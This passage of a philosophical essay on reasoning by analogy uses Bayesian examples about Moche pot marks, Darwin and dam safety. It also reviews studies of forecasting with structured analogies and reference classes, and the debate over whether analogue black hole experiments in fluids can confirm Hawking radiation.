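One solution is to use the analogy to estimate a new hypothesis's initial probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought analogy was among the most important ways to show that a hypothesis is serious, meaning probable enough at the start that later observations could make it the most probable one.

Darwin's letter fits this account well. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analogy and his other background knowledge gave natural selection a starting probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. He mentions five groups of facts that natural selection might explain: geographical distribution, the succession of fossils, classification, the structure of organisms and the growth of embryos. If each group were four times as likely given natural selection as without it, and the groups were independent in the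 required sense, the combined ratio would be 4⁵, or 1,024. The odds would become 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If the starting probability were one in a million, the same facts would raise it only to about 0.1%.

So a very slight starting probability can be enough if plenty of evidence follows. The figure of four is generous, though, because much of what Darwin listed would also be likely if species shared ancestors but something other than selection had changed them. To that extent, the facts support common descent more than they support natural selection. Reid's starting probability may have been no lower than Darwin's, but he had no further facts to raise it.

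### Changing one's mind without a rule

Setting a starting probability doesn't help with a hypothesis that people have been discussing for years. An archaeologist may reread old excavation reports, notice a parallel that everyone had missed, and become more confident in a familiar interpretation without any new finds.

Some Bayesians accept that a person can reasonably revise a starting probability after hearing a good argument, but they offer no rule for how far to move. That leaves no way to check the revision. If two archaeologists both start at 30% and read the same reports, and one moves to 60% while the other moves to 35%, the theory gives no grounds for faulting either of them.

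A fixed rule would be easier to check, but the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising confidence without new evidence will accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

For example, suppose a woman is 30% confident that the Moche used their marks to tell their pots apart. Her rule is to add 20 percentage points the day after she hears a good analogy, and she heard one this morning. A bookmaker who knows her rule offers to trade tickets that pay £100 if the claim is true. Today she thinks £30 is a fair price, so she sells him a ticket for £30. Tomorrow she will think £50 is fair, so she will buy an identical ticket from him for £50. If the claim is true, she will pay out £100 and collect £100, and if it is false, neither ticket will pay. She will lose £20 either way, and anyone who knows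 her rule can predict the loss today.

The objection shows that she should not have two prices for the same ticket when she knows in advance that nothing but the price will change in between. It does not show that analogies are worthless. If the analogy justifies 50%, she should be 50% confident today. People who revise their beliefs without a rule avoid this trap, because no bookmaker can predict what they will do, but others then have no rule to check them against.

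The more common mistake is to count the same similarities twice. Someone may think a claim is 30% likely because of certain similarities, then raise her estimate to 50% after hearing an advocate list them. Before changing an estimate, it helps to ask whether it already takes those similarities into account. If she had overlooked them, raising the estimate corrects a mistake, but otherwise it should stay at 30%.

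### Acting without believing

High stakes, which people sometimes cite to defend a weak analogy, can be a good reason to act, but they do not make the conclusion any more probable. In the Northwick Park drug trial, the doctors could have waited to see how the first man reacted. Suppose that, if the drug was dangerous, the harm prevented by waiting would have outweighed the lost time and money 1,000 to 1. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 1 in 1,000. Doctors who were 99% sure that the drug was safe should therefore have waited, even though they did not believe it was dangerous.

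Keeping the probability separate from the stakes matters because other decisions depend on the same probability. If the doctors had raised their estimate from 1% to 50% because the stakes were high, they might have cancelled the trial and abandoned a possible treatment for leukaemia. A 1% risk could justify delaying the trial without justifying its cancellation.

As with Franklin's experiment, a weak analogy is enough to act on if every probability it leaves open would lead to the same decision. Suppose an engineer notices that a dam resembles one that collapsed, but can only narrow the chance of a collapse this year to between 0.1% and 5%. A collapse would cost 10,000 units, so the expected loss is between 10 and 500 units. If drilling test holes costs 5 units and would reveal any fault in time to repair it cheaply, drilling is worthwhile even if the chance of a collapse is only 0.1%.

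Emptying the reservoir would do 200 units of harm, mostly by leaving a city without water. That is worthwhile only if the chance of collapse is above 2%, and her analogy can't establish whether it is. Repeating that a collapse would be terrible doesn't help, because the 10,000 units of harm assigned to a collapse already account for that. She needs a better estimate of the probability, which the test holes would provide.

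## Do several analogies add up, and how accurate are they?

While she waits for the test holes, the engineer may remember a second dam that collapsed, and then a third. These should worry her more only if they are independent, so that each adds new evidence. If one firm poured bad concrete into all three, they are a single example of what bad concrete does, and she mainly needs to know what concrete is in her own dam.

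The marks on Moche pots show how much independence matters. Suppose an archaeologist thinks there is a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that Moche potters used the marks to find their own pots in a shared kiln. The marks might instead have named the buyer or recorded a tax. She then visits a village in Peru where potters mark their pots to find them in a shared kiln. She estimates that the chance of finding this custom there is 30% if the Moche had it, since it could have survived, and 10% if they didn't, since later potters could have invented it. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

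A second village turns out to have the same custom. If the two villages have had no contact since Moche times, finding it in the second also has a ratio of 3. The odds become 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. But if the second village learned the custom from the first, she should expect to find it there whether or not the Moche had it. The ratio is then 1 and the probability stays at 25%.

| What she knows about the second village | Its likelihood ratio | Probability after both villages |
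|---|---|---|
| It had no contact with the first | 3 | 50% |
| There is an even chance that it copied the first | About 1.2 | 28% |
| It copied the first | 1 | 25% |

The middle row shows that even a suspicion of copying removes most of the second village's value as evidence. If the second village copied the first, it is certain to have the custom. With a 0.5 chance of copying, the chance of finding the custom there is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65, if the Moche had it, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, if they did not. Anthropologists call this problem of copying Galton's problem. When Edward Tylor presented a count of customs in several hundred societies in the 1880s, Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had borrowed their customs from one another.

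Two analogies can also depend on the same assumption. Suppose a colleague points out that villagers who share an oven sometimes cut marks into their loaves. The bakers didn't learn this from the potters, but both comparisons assume that the Moche shared kilns. If the archaeologist had already accepted that people who share an oven mark their goods, and the loaves show nothing more, the probability stays at 25%. And if she is only 40% confident that the Moche shared kilns, no number of comparisons that assume they did can raise the probability of the claim above 40%.

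### Does a second example strengthen a classification?

People also use analogies to classify things, often by comparing them with imaginary cases. Someone who wonders whether it is wrong to open a neighbour's letter may decide that it is like reading her diary. Many philosophers think that after one clear case, further cases add nothing, but Botting (2017) argues in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies* that they do add something.

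Botting prefers to treat analogies as evidence, and compares them with tosses of a coin. If 100 tosses give 50 heads and another 100 give 50 more, the estimated chance of heads stays at 0.5 but becomes more secure. If the next 100 give 80 heads, the estimate rises to 180 out of 300, or 0.6. Further analogies can likewise make an estimate more secure or change it. He is arguing against people who treat each analogy as a deduction from a general principle. On their view, four analogies support a conclusion only as well as the best one does, and the other three just give an opponent more to refute.

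Botting recognises that people may have classified the second source only by its resemblance to the first, in which case citing both counts the first one twice. For example, a lawyer whose client was hurt by a badly repaired boiler could cite both the case of the snail in the ginger beer and the case of the collapsed lift. But the court decided the lift case by comparing it with the snail case, so the two are not independent evidence that the principle is right.

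A second source case helps more when it has the feature for a different reason. Reading someone's diary is wrong because it invades her privacy, and borrowing her bicycle without asking is wrong because it belongs to her. Opening her letter resembles both, so someone who cares little about privacy may still accept the comparison with the bicycle. Botting calls his view only an intuition and says it changed after he read another philosopher's paper. That is weak support for a general theory, but his view is better supported in cases like the letter, where one comparison could fail without affecting the other.

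### Old pots and living potters

Archaeologists use ethnographic analogy when they interpret the remains of a past society by comparing that society with one that somebody has observed. Some have wanted to give up such analogies altogether, because past societies may have been unlike any that survive.

The philosopher Alison Wylie replied to them in *The Reaction Against Analogy* (1985). Several of her criteria match the textbook guidelines, and she also wanted varied sources. But she gave most weight to whether the features depend on one another, which she thought archaeologists could investigate in both the living society and the past one.

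An archaeologist could find out whether living potters who fire their pots alone also mark them. If they don't, the marks probably depend on sharing a kiln. She could also examine excavated pots. If each mark belonged to one potter, pots with the same mark should share small details of workmanship, such as how the rim is finished. If the marks named buyers, pots with the same mark should turn up in the same houses.

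In later work, Wylie borrowed the philosopher Charles Peirce's image of an argument as a cable, which can hold even if several of its strands break, rather than a chain, which fails if one link does. The study of rims adds a new strand to the argument about Moche pots because it doesn't rely on what living potters say. Evidence from a third village would add much less if its potters might have learned from those in the other two.

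The philosopher Adrian Currie argued in *Ethnographic Analogy, the Comparative Method, and Archaeological Special Pleading* (2016) that archaeologists reason from analogy much as biologists do. Biologists infer what an extinct animal was like from its living relatives, which may have inherited the same features, or from unrelated animals that live in a similar way. The first kind of inference is stronger if the feature changes slowly, and the second is stronger if the feature has evolved separately many times. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved streamlined bodies separately, so they are three independent examples of fast swimming leading to that shape. Porpoises would not be a fourth, because they and dolphins inherited their shape from a common ancestor.

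Currie concludes that archaeologists should judge each ethnographic analogy on the evidence about that case, rather than accept or reject the whole method. In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), he calls scientists who study the deep past "methodological omnivores" because they combine whatever traces, models and comparisons they can find.

Research on San rock art combines several kinds of evidence in this way. In the 1870s, Wilhelm Bleek and Lucy Lloyd wrote down what San people told them about their beliefs, and anthropologists later watched San healers dance themselves into a trance. Some painted figures bend forward and bleed from the nose, as the dancers did. In 1988 the archaeologists David Lewis-Williams and Thomas Dowson added laboratory evidence. People in altered states of consciousness report seeing grids, dots and zigzags, and similar shapes appear in the paintings.

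These comparisons draw on different knowledge, since what San people said about their dances doesn't depend on how the human visual system works. Both still assume that the artists painted what they experienced in a trance. The comparison with the dances is stronger. A bent figure with a bleeding nose is hard to explain without the dance, but people draw zigzags for many reasons, so a zigzag has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The argument about the European caves has to rely mostly on shapes like zigzags, because nobody recorded what the painters believed.

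### From a few analogies to a reference class

A person who knows of enough similar cases can count their outcomes instead of comparing their features. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a school curriculum in Israel. He asked each team member how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with long experience of such work to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

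The similar projects were a reference class, a set of past cases whose record people use to predict a new one. In *The outside view*, Collins advises forecasters to start from the class's record and adjust cautiously for anything unusual about their own case. The team had instead started from its own plans, which did not include the delays that had held up the other projects.

A single analogy doesn't show how much outcomes vary. Officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine relied only on the record of Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. If such a port had a major spill once every 30 years on average, it would still have about a 60% chance of going 15 years without one, so a clean record of that length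 would be weak evidence of safety.

Choosing a class is difficult because every case belongs to many. Kahneman's project was a curriculum project, a project run by academics and a project for a government ministry, and each class might have a different failure rate. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but usually contains fewer examples. Suppose 40 of 100 curriculum projects failed, including three of the four that psychologists ran. That doesn't show that psychologists fail more often, because even with a true failure rate of 40%, at least three of four projects would fail 18% of the time.

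A broad class has the opposite fault, since its members may have little to do with each other. The blog post *The Outside View's Domain* starts with an argument from Plato's *Phaedo* that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, so life must come from death just as death comes from life. Plato's class is pairs of opposites, but whatever wakes a sleeper has no known connection with what happens to the dead. A useful class groups cases by something that affects the outcome, so choosing one requires the same judgement of relevance as a single analogy. People can also choose a class because they like the answer it gives, much as critics say that people hand-pick analogies about AI.

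### Irrelevant reminders of past wars

Experiments suggest that people often judge relevance badly. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described three in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In one, he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

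He then asked 42 political science students to recommend a response to an imaginary international crisis. Some read a version with small reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees who fled in boxcars, and others read one with reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees who fled in small boats. The students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention, even though how refugees travel has no bearing on whether to defend a country. The groups were small, and the students had little information beyond the story.

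Newer work on real events found weaker effects. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments, three of them preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before analysing the data. In two of the experiments, some participants read that harshness towards Germany in 1919 had led to the Second World War, and others read that leniency in 1938 had. They then read that the United States had been either harsh or lenient in nuclear negotiations with Iran. The researchers expected people to predict a worse outcome when American policy matched the mistake they had just read about.

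Among 392 British participants, those who had read about harshness in 1919 fitted the prediction, but those who had read about leniency in 1938 tended to go against it. Across all four experiments, the effect was only 0.08 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), but it was 0.24 among people who knew less about the current situation. Ghilani and colleagues gave participants explicit lessons, whereas Gilovich used irrelevant details, so their work does not repeat his experiment. But their results suggest that an analogy has most influence on people who know little else about the target.

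Politicians can use this influence. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments on imaginary foreign policy decisions, with 4,444 American respondents. When the president justified a decision with a historical analogy, belief that he had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Analogies worked better than an appeal to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. None of these experiments could show whether analogies make people more accurate, because the imaginary crises had no real outcome and the researchers did not score the predictions about Iran.

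### Forecasting real conflicts

To measure accuracy, Green and Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over the water behind a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already ended and asked experts to choose the outcome of each conflict from a list of three to six.

Some experts simply made a forecast. Others used what the researchers call structured analogies:

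1. The expert lists as many similar conflicts as possible.
2. She notes how each one resembles the target and differs from it, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10.
3. She decides which outcome on the list is closest to the way each past conflict ended.
4. The researchers take the outcome of her highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
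| Experts without a method | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Experts who thought of one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Green and Armstrong (2007) repeated the main percentages when they published the study in a journal. Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, but forecasts made with them were right 92% of the time about the dam and only 8% of the time about the takeover. The overall figure of 46% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a new case. The researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random. Structured analogies took more work, and experts who were willing to do it, or who could think of several analogies, may have been better forecasters anyway.

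The researchers also tried pooling all 210 analogies instead of using only each expert's closest one. Four ways of pooling gave 39% or 40% accuracy, compared with 46% for the closest analogy alone. Experts who could think of more analogies were more accurate, possibly because they were more likely to have a good one among them. Adding the analogies together did not help, and one reason may be that the conflicts one person remembers all reflect the same view of the dispute, so they are not independent evidence.

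Experts did worse when they overrode their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's own forecast disagreed with the outcomes of the analogies she had listed. These forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time. Neither long experience nor discussing the problem with others helped. Confident forecasts weren't more accurate, either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study of unaided forecasts, in which experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they were confident about and 41% of the 35 they were unsure of.

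### Investors and students

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports a test with private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies. A reference class of past investments worked better than a few analogies the investors already knew well. This seems to conflict with Green and Armstrong's result for pooled analogies, but they pooled whatever their experts happened to remember, whereas someone building a reference class looks for past cases of a given kind, including forgettable ones. Investments are also far more numerous and more alike than disputes over dams.

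Thinking about past cases can also help with everyday forecasts. Green and Armstrong describe a 1994 experiment in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Most were too optimistic, but those who first recalled similar tasks were less so, and they were about twice as likely as the others to finish by the time they had predicted.

Choosing the right source for an analogy is a separate skill. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) tested it with 199 business school students. Every student read two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour with weak beams of radiation that meet from several directions. In the other, sailors say that dolphins pushed them to safety, but nobody hears from the sailors whom dolphins pushed out to sea.

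Each student then tried to solve one of two problems. In one, a factory needed more supplies than either road or rail could carry, and the solution was to split them between several routes, as the doctor split the radiation. In the other, a training course had worked well for volunteers who completed it but failed when the company made it compulsory. As with the sailors, the company had heard only from people for whom things had gone well.

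| After a hint that one story would help | Factory problem | Training problem |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 46 | 46 |
| Said they used the right story | 12 (26%) | 18 (39%) |
| Said they used the wrong story | 6 | 6 |
| Used the right analogy to solve the problem | 4 (9%) | 17 (37%) |

Students were right 67% of the time when they named the radiation story and 75% of the time when they named the dolphin story. Picking at random would have been right about 50% of the time. Students more often missed the useful story altogether, even after the hint, than named the wrong one. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, participants read only one story, and 14 of 28 solved the problem after a hint. Having to choose between stories may explain some of the difference between the two studies, though the factory problem may also be harder. Puranam and colleagues tested students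 who were new to strategy, so experienced managers might do better.

### Claims that nobody can score

Researchers can only measure accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked, so their results come from strikes, investments and puzzles. People probably make the same mistakes about claims that nobody can check, because Gilovich's students relied on irrelevant details, and the conflict experts abandoned their own analogies, before any outcome could have corrected them. The mistakes may be worse for uncheckable claims, because people never find out they were wrong and so cannot learn which similarities to distrust.

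There is less reason to expect the improvements to carry over. Green and Armstrong knew how the eight conflicts had ended, so they could check that the closest analogy did better than a pool. We can't check in the same way which method suits the Moche marks, because nobody can look up what they meant. Listing several analogies and writing down their differences is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and may reveal a better source, but a forecaster's success rate in pay disputes is almost no evidence about the Moche.

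Archaeologists could get a more useful figure by testing themselves on similar questions with known answers. They might choose 20 kinds of mark or tool whose purpose is recorded in old documents, and ask colleagues who haven't read the documents to infer each purpose from living parallels. If the colleagues got 14 right, that would be some reason to start at about 70% for a similar interpretation of the Moche marks. But this step is itself an argument from analogy, from societies that left documents to one that left none. Most documented societies are more recent than the Moche, so their customs have had less time to change, and 70% is more likely to be too high than too low.

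## Can an experiment on a stand-in confirm a claim about something out of reach?

In that test, the documented societies would be stand-ins for the Moche. A stand-in is an accessible system that people study in place of a target they cannot reach. Physicists can often go further than archaeologists by building a stand-in and experimenting on it. How much they can learn about the target from the results depends on what they already know about the target.

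Stand-ins work best when people know that the same equation describes both systems. Teachers use the comparison between a wire and a water pipe as an illustration, but it can also yield predictions:

voltage = current × electrical resistance

pressure difference = flow × resistance of the pipe

Suppose an engineer joins two pipes end to end, and the second resists the flow twice as much as the first. She measures a third of the pressure drop along the first pipe and two thirds along the second. If she then connects two wires end to end across a 12-volt battery, with resistances in the same ratio, she can expect 4 volts across the first and 8 across the second. But doubling the pressure doubles the flow only while the water flows smoothly. Once the flow becomes turbulent, the pipes are a poor guide to the wires.

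Fluids can also stand in for solids. The stress across a twisted steel shaft obeys the same equation as the speed of a frictionless fluid circulating in a container of the same cross-section. Fluid passing a small round post reaches twice its usual speed at the post's sides, so a small round hole drilled along the shaft doubles the stress beside it.

Engineers can rely on this prediction, although Hesse thought that formal analogies like this one were useless for prediction. They can rely on it because people have twisted many shafts and know that steel obeys the equation. The fluid saves them from solving the equation, but it does not test whether the equation is true of steel. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2019) makes a similar point about a pendulum and an oscillating electrical circuit. Physicists can treat these as the same kind of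 system because they can examine both.

Nobody can examine a black hole in this way. Some physicists and philosophers still hope that experiments on fluids, used as stand-ins, can help show that a prediction about black holes is true, even though nobody has tested the equations behind the prediction on black holes themselves.

### Hawking's prediction

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that light cannot escape, and its boundary is called the event horizon. In 1974 the physicist Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should still give off faint heat radiation. He used quantum theory to describe fields such as light, and treated space and time as a fixed, curved background, as in general relativity. In quantum theory, a field fluctuates even in empty space, where it is in its lowest-energy state. Hawking found that if a field starts in this state before a star collapses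 into a black hole, a distant observer will later detect particles coming from the hole.

The temperature of this radiation depends on the mass of the hole:

temperature ≈ 0.00000006 kelvin × (mass of the Sun ÷ mass of the hole)

The whole sky glows with microwaves left over from the early universe, at a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would be more than 40 million times colder than that, and heavier ones colder still. Only a black hole lighter than the Moon would be warmer than the sky, and nobody has found one, though astronomers have searched for bursts of radiation from tiny black holes that might have formed in the early universe. *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes* (2025) says direct verification still seems "quite impossible".

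There is also a reason to doubt Hawking's calculation. Gravity stretches the radiation as it climbs away from the horizon, so its wavelength shrinks if we trace it backwards in time. Near a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the wavelength halves about every 14 millionths of a second as we trace it back. A wavelength that ends up at tens of kilometres therefore shrinks below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, in less than two thousandths of a second. The calculation relies on general relativity even at that scale, where physicists expect the theory to fail and have no tested replacement. They call this the trans-Planckian problem.

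### Sound that cannot get upstream

In a seminar in 1972, the physicist William Unruh compared light in a black hole to the scream of a fish going over a waterfall. The water speeds up as it falls. Once the fish passes the point where the water moves faster than sound travels through it, the water carries the scream down, and no fish upstream can hear it. In 1981 Unruh showed that small sound waves in such a flow obey an equation of the same form as the one Hawking had used. Physicists call these flows dumb holes, because no sound comes out of them.

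| | Fluid | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| What cannot escape | Sound | Light |
| Quantity that shapes the waves' paths | (speed of sound)² − (speed of flow)² | (speed of light)² − 2GM/r |
| Where it reaches zero | The flow reaches the speed of sound | The escape speed reaches the speed of light |

Here G is the constant in Newton's law of gravity, M is the mass of the black hole and r is the distance from its centre. The two quantities match if the flow speed increases towards the centre in the same way as the escape speed. Unruh could then repeat Hawking's calculation for sound. It predicts that the fluid will give off phonons, the smallest possible units of sound, at a temperature that depends on how sharply the flow speeds up at the horizon.

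The fluid imitates how waves move through curved space, but not how mass curves it. Even this limited likeness depends on assumptions about the fluid. *The latest frontier in analogue gravity* (Field, 2021) lists them, including no friction, no swirling, a constant speed of sound and waves that are small compared with the flow. Field finds that actual experiments satisfy them very rarely, if ever.

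Unruh's fluid is particularly useful for thinking about the trans-Planckian problem. Sound waves can't be shorter than the gaps between atoms, so the equation for a smooth fluid, like general relativity, fails at very short wavelengths, but physicists understand atoms. In 1995 Unruh calculated numerically what happens if sound at short wavelengths behaves more as it does in a fluid made of atoms, and he still found the radiation. He reasoned that if the failure of the smooth-fluid equation doesn't stop a dumb hole from radiating, the failure of general relativity may not stop a black hole either.

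### What the experiments measured

Unruh's original design is hard to build. For water forced through a nozzle with a one-millimetre radius, the predicted temperature is around a millionth of a kelvin, which nobody could detect in water at 300 kelvin. Accelerating a fluid to the speed of sound also creates shock waves and turbulence.

In 2002 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold proposed using waves on the surface of shallow water instead, since these travel much more slowly. An obstacle on the bed of a tank makes the water above it shallower, which speeds up the flow and slows down the waves. If the flow starts at 40% of the waves' speed, halving the depth raises that to about 113%, and waves coming from downstream can no longer get past the obstacle. Because the waves cannot get in, the tank imitates a white hole, which is a black hole with time reversed.

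Silke Weinfurtner, Unruh and others reported such an experiment in 2011. They sent long waves against the current and measured the pairs of short waves that these turned into near the obstacle. The relative strengths of the two short waves varied with frequency as Hawking's formula for heat radiation predicts. But the experimenters stimulated the effect by making the incoming waves themselves, whereas a black hole would have to radiate spontaneously. They also measured only ordinary waves, not quantum effects. In 2014 Florent Michel and Renaud Parentani reproduced the measurements fairly well in a numerical model in which the current never quite exceeded the speed of the longest waves, and proposed a different interpretation.

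In 2016 the physicist Jeff Steinhauer reported spontaneous radiation in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they behave as a single quantum fluid. He made part of the cloud flow faster than sound. Hawking's theory predicts that each phonon that escapes has a partner that falls in, so Steinhauer looked for the radiation indirectly, through matching ripples in the cloud's density on either side of the horizon. From these he concluded that the partners were entangled, meaning they were linked more closely than any ordinary waves could be. Nobody could make the same measurement on a black hole, because one partner would be inside it.

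Three years later, Crowther and colleagues noted that nobody had reproduced this result, and another physicist, Ulf Leonhardt, had disputed its statistics. Steinhauer's group reported in 2019 that the radiation's temperature agreed with the prediction, and in 2021 that the radiation stays steady for a time. These results strengthen the claim about the condensate, but they are not independent replications. *A Brief Review of Quantum Tunneling* (2025) adds that another effect of fast flow may have influenced some of the observations.

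### The argument that the experiments can confirm

Suppose that these doubts disappear and everyone agrees that the fluids radiate. The argument from there to black holes has four premises:

1. The fluid model describes the fluid accurately.
2. Hawking's model describes black holes accurately.
3. The two models have the same mathematical form.
4. The fluid gives off the predicted radiation.
5. Therefore black holes give off radiation too.

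Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017) defend an argument of this kind in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*. They think it can be much stronger than Reid's argument about life on other planets, partly because an experiment produces new evidence and so avoids the problem of old evidence.

They accept that matching equations are not enough. Their example is Priestley's comparison of the laws of gravity and electricity. Later physics explains why the two laws have the same form. Both forces spread out in three dimensions, and quantum theory attributes both to particles without mass. In four dimensions of space, both would weaken with the cube of the distance. The weak nuclear force, which acts through heavy particles, follows a different law. This explanation provides evidence from outside either law that their likeness is no accident.

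For dumb holes and black holes, Dardashti and colleagues look for similar support in the idea that Hawking radiation is universal, meaning that it doesn't depend on what a system is made of at the smallest scale. In 2005 Unruh and Schützhold proved that, under certain assumptions, the details of what happens at short wavelengths make almost no difference to the radiation. They assumed that the usual equations fail only near the horizon, and that the shortest waves behave most simply to someone falling freely. They also assumed that these waves start in their lowest-energy state and that conditions around them change slowly.

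The proof is only theoretical, so Dardashti and colleagues also wanted experiments on many different systems, such as water, cold atoms and light in glass. If all of them radiated despite their different microscopic physics, that would be evidence that the microscopic details don't matter in general, and therefore don't matter in black holes. They acknowledged that experiments at the time had not provided this evidence.

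### Does this assume what is in question?

Crowther and colleagues accept the premises about the fluid and the mathematics, and grant Steinhauer's result for the sake of argument, but they object to the second premise. Hawking's model implies that black holes radiate, so anyone who assumes that the model describes them accurately has already assumed the conclusion. Experiments on fluids can show that anything Hawking's model describes will radiate, but not that the model describes real black holes.

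The proof of universality doesn't close this gap, because nobody knows whether black holes meet its conditions. Crowther and colleagues think one of these conditions is probably false, namely that the shortest waves behave most simply from one particular point of view. If that were true, the laws of physics would not be the same for all steadily moving observers, and experiments have found no sign of such a difference.

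They also worry that, on the opposing view, physicists could become ever more certain that black holes radiate "without ever looking at a black hole". They compare this with a dispute over whether the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious. Someone who thinks that anything organised in the right way is conscious might count each conscious human as further evidence. But a thousand more conscious humans would not persuade someone who doubts that organisation is what matters.

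Evans and Thébault, in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that every argument from evidence starts by treating its conclusion as possible. Someone who gives zero probability to the claim that all ravens are black will not change her mind however many black ravens she sees. If starting with some probability that black holes radiate is circular, so is all learning from experience.

They also point to the centres of stars. Nobody can take a sample from the core of the Sun, and light from the core does not reach us directly. Physicists still had good evidence about the nuclear reactions there, based on light from the surfaces of stars and experiments with particle accelerators. Later they detected neutrinos, particles that pass straight out of the core. The first counts did not match the theory, and physicists could explain the mismatch only after discovering that neutrinos change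 type on the way.

This example shows that scientists can investigate a target they cannot reach, but nuclei in an accelerator are a better source than a dumb hole. They are the same kind of thing as the nuclei in a star, whereas a cloud of cold atoms is a different kind of thing from curved space. Evans and Thébault answer that physicists can test inferences between different kinds of system, for example by using results in water to predict what cold atoms will do. Successful predictions would make such inferences more credible. However, physicists already understand the microscopic physics of every system they could use in these tests, and the doubt about black holes arises because nobody understands the microscopic physics of black holes.

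### Nappo and Cangiotti's middle position

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, reject both positions. They agree that the proof of universality can't carry the weight that Dardashti and colleagues put on it, and they think that piling up different fluids adds little. But they also think that the circularity objection proves too much. When Galileo inferred mountains on the Moon, he relied on light travelling in straight lines there, which nobody had tested. (His assumption was safer than Hawking's, though, since people had seen light travel straight everywhere they had looked, and nobody has tested any theory at the Planck scale.)

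Their own case rests on material analogy, and they argue that dumb holes satisfy Hesse's three conditions. Dumb holes and black holes both have a stable boundary that traps waves and a top speed for those waves, and the usual equations for both should fail at very short wavelengths. Physicists can accept these similarities without first accepting that Hawking's model is right about radiation. If a fluid still radiates even though its equation fails at short wavelengths, that is some reason to think black holes may too.

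Invented figures can show how much support this might provide. Suppose there is a 50% chance that physics at short wavelengths makes no difference to the radiation in either fluids or black holes. If this claim is true, black holes have a 90% chance of radiating, and if it is false, 50%. Their overall chance of radiating is then 70%. Suppose also that the fluid has a 95% chance of radiating if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false.

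| Result | Claim about short wavelengths | Black holes radiate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 50% | 70% |
| The fluid radiates | 58% | 73% |
| The fluid does not radiate | 14% | 56% |

Success raises the probability by only three percentage points, because physicists expected it anyway, while failure would have lowered it by fourteen. No number of successful experiments could raise it above 90%, because even if the claim about short wavelengths were certain, something else might stop black holes from radiating. Crowther and colleagues acknowledge that confidence would have such a ceiling.

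Their charge of circularity still applies to the gap between the 90% and the 50%. Someone who sees no connection between fluids and black holes would use the same figure for both, and then no result in a fluid could change her estimate. Evans and Thébault's reply does not answer the charge, because it shows only that the starting probability may be above zero. Nappo and Cangiotti give reasons for a gap, but they describe the resulting support as limited, because the similarities are few and nobody knows of a common mechanism. They also leave open whether any actual experiment is close enough to the ideal one they discuss.

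The two sides in favour of the experiments disagree about which fluids physicists should use. In a later paper, Dardashti and colleagues recommended fluids whose physics is poorly understood, since radiation from them would be more surprising. Nappo and Cangiotti recommend well-understood fluids, because an experimenter who doesn't understand the fluid can't tell Hawking radiation from some other signal. They would also rather make the stand-in more like a black hole than more exotic.

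### Curiel's eleven differences

Nappo and Cangiotti think nobody knows of a critical difference between dumb holes and black holes, and they quote Unruh's remark that it is hard to imagine what could make black holes behave differently. Failing to imagine a difference is weak evidence that none exists, since the developers of TGN1412 had not imagined the difference between monkeys and people that probably caused their trial to fail. In *Dumb Hole Disanalogies* (2021), the philosopher Curiel lists eleven differences that follow from known physics.

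| Black hole | Dumb hole |
|---|---|
| Space and the field that radiates are two separate things | One fluid plays both parts |
| Traps what falls in | Some versions are white holes, which keep things out |
| The waves that fall in have negative energy | All the waves have positive energy |
| Should radiate over a very wide range of temperatures | Cold-atom versions work only near absolute zero |
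| The radiation takes on its thermal form away from the horizon | It does so at the horizon |
| Curved in every direction | Matches only a small patch, curved in one direction |
| Has its own scale of distance and time | Matches only up to a change of scale |
| Nothing gets back out through the horizon | Some high-pitched sound does |
| The horizon moves at the speed of light | The horizon moves faster than sound |
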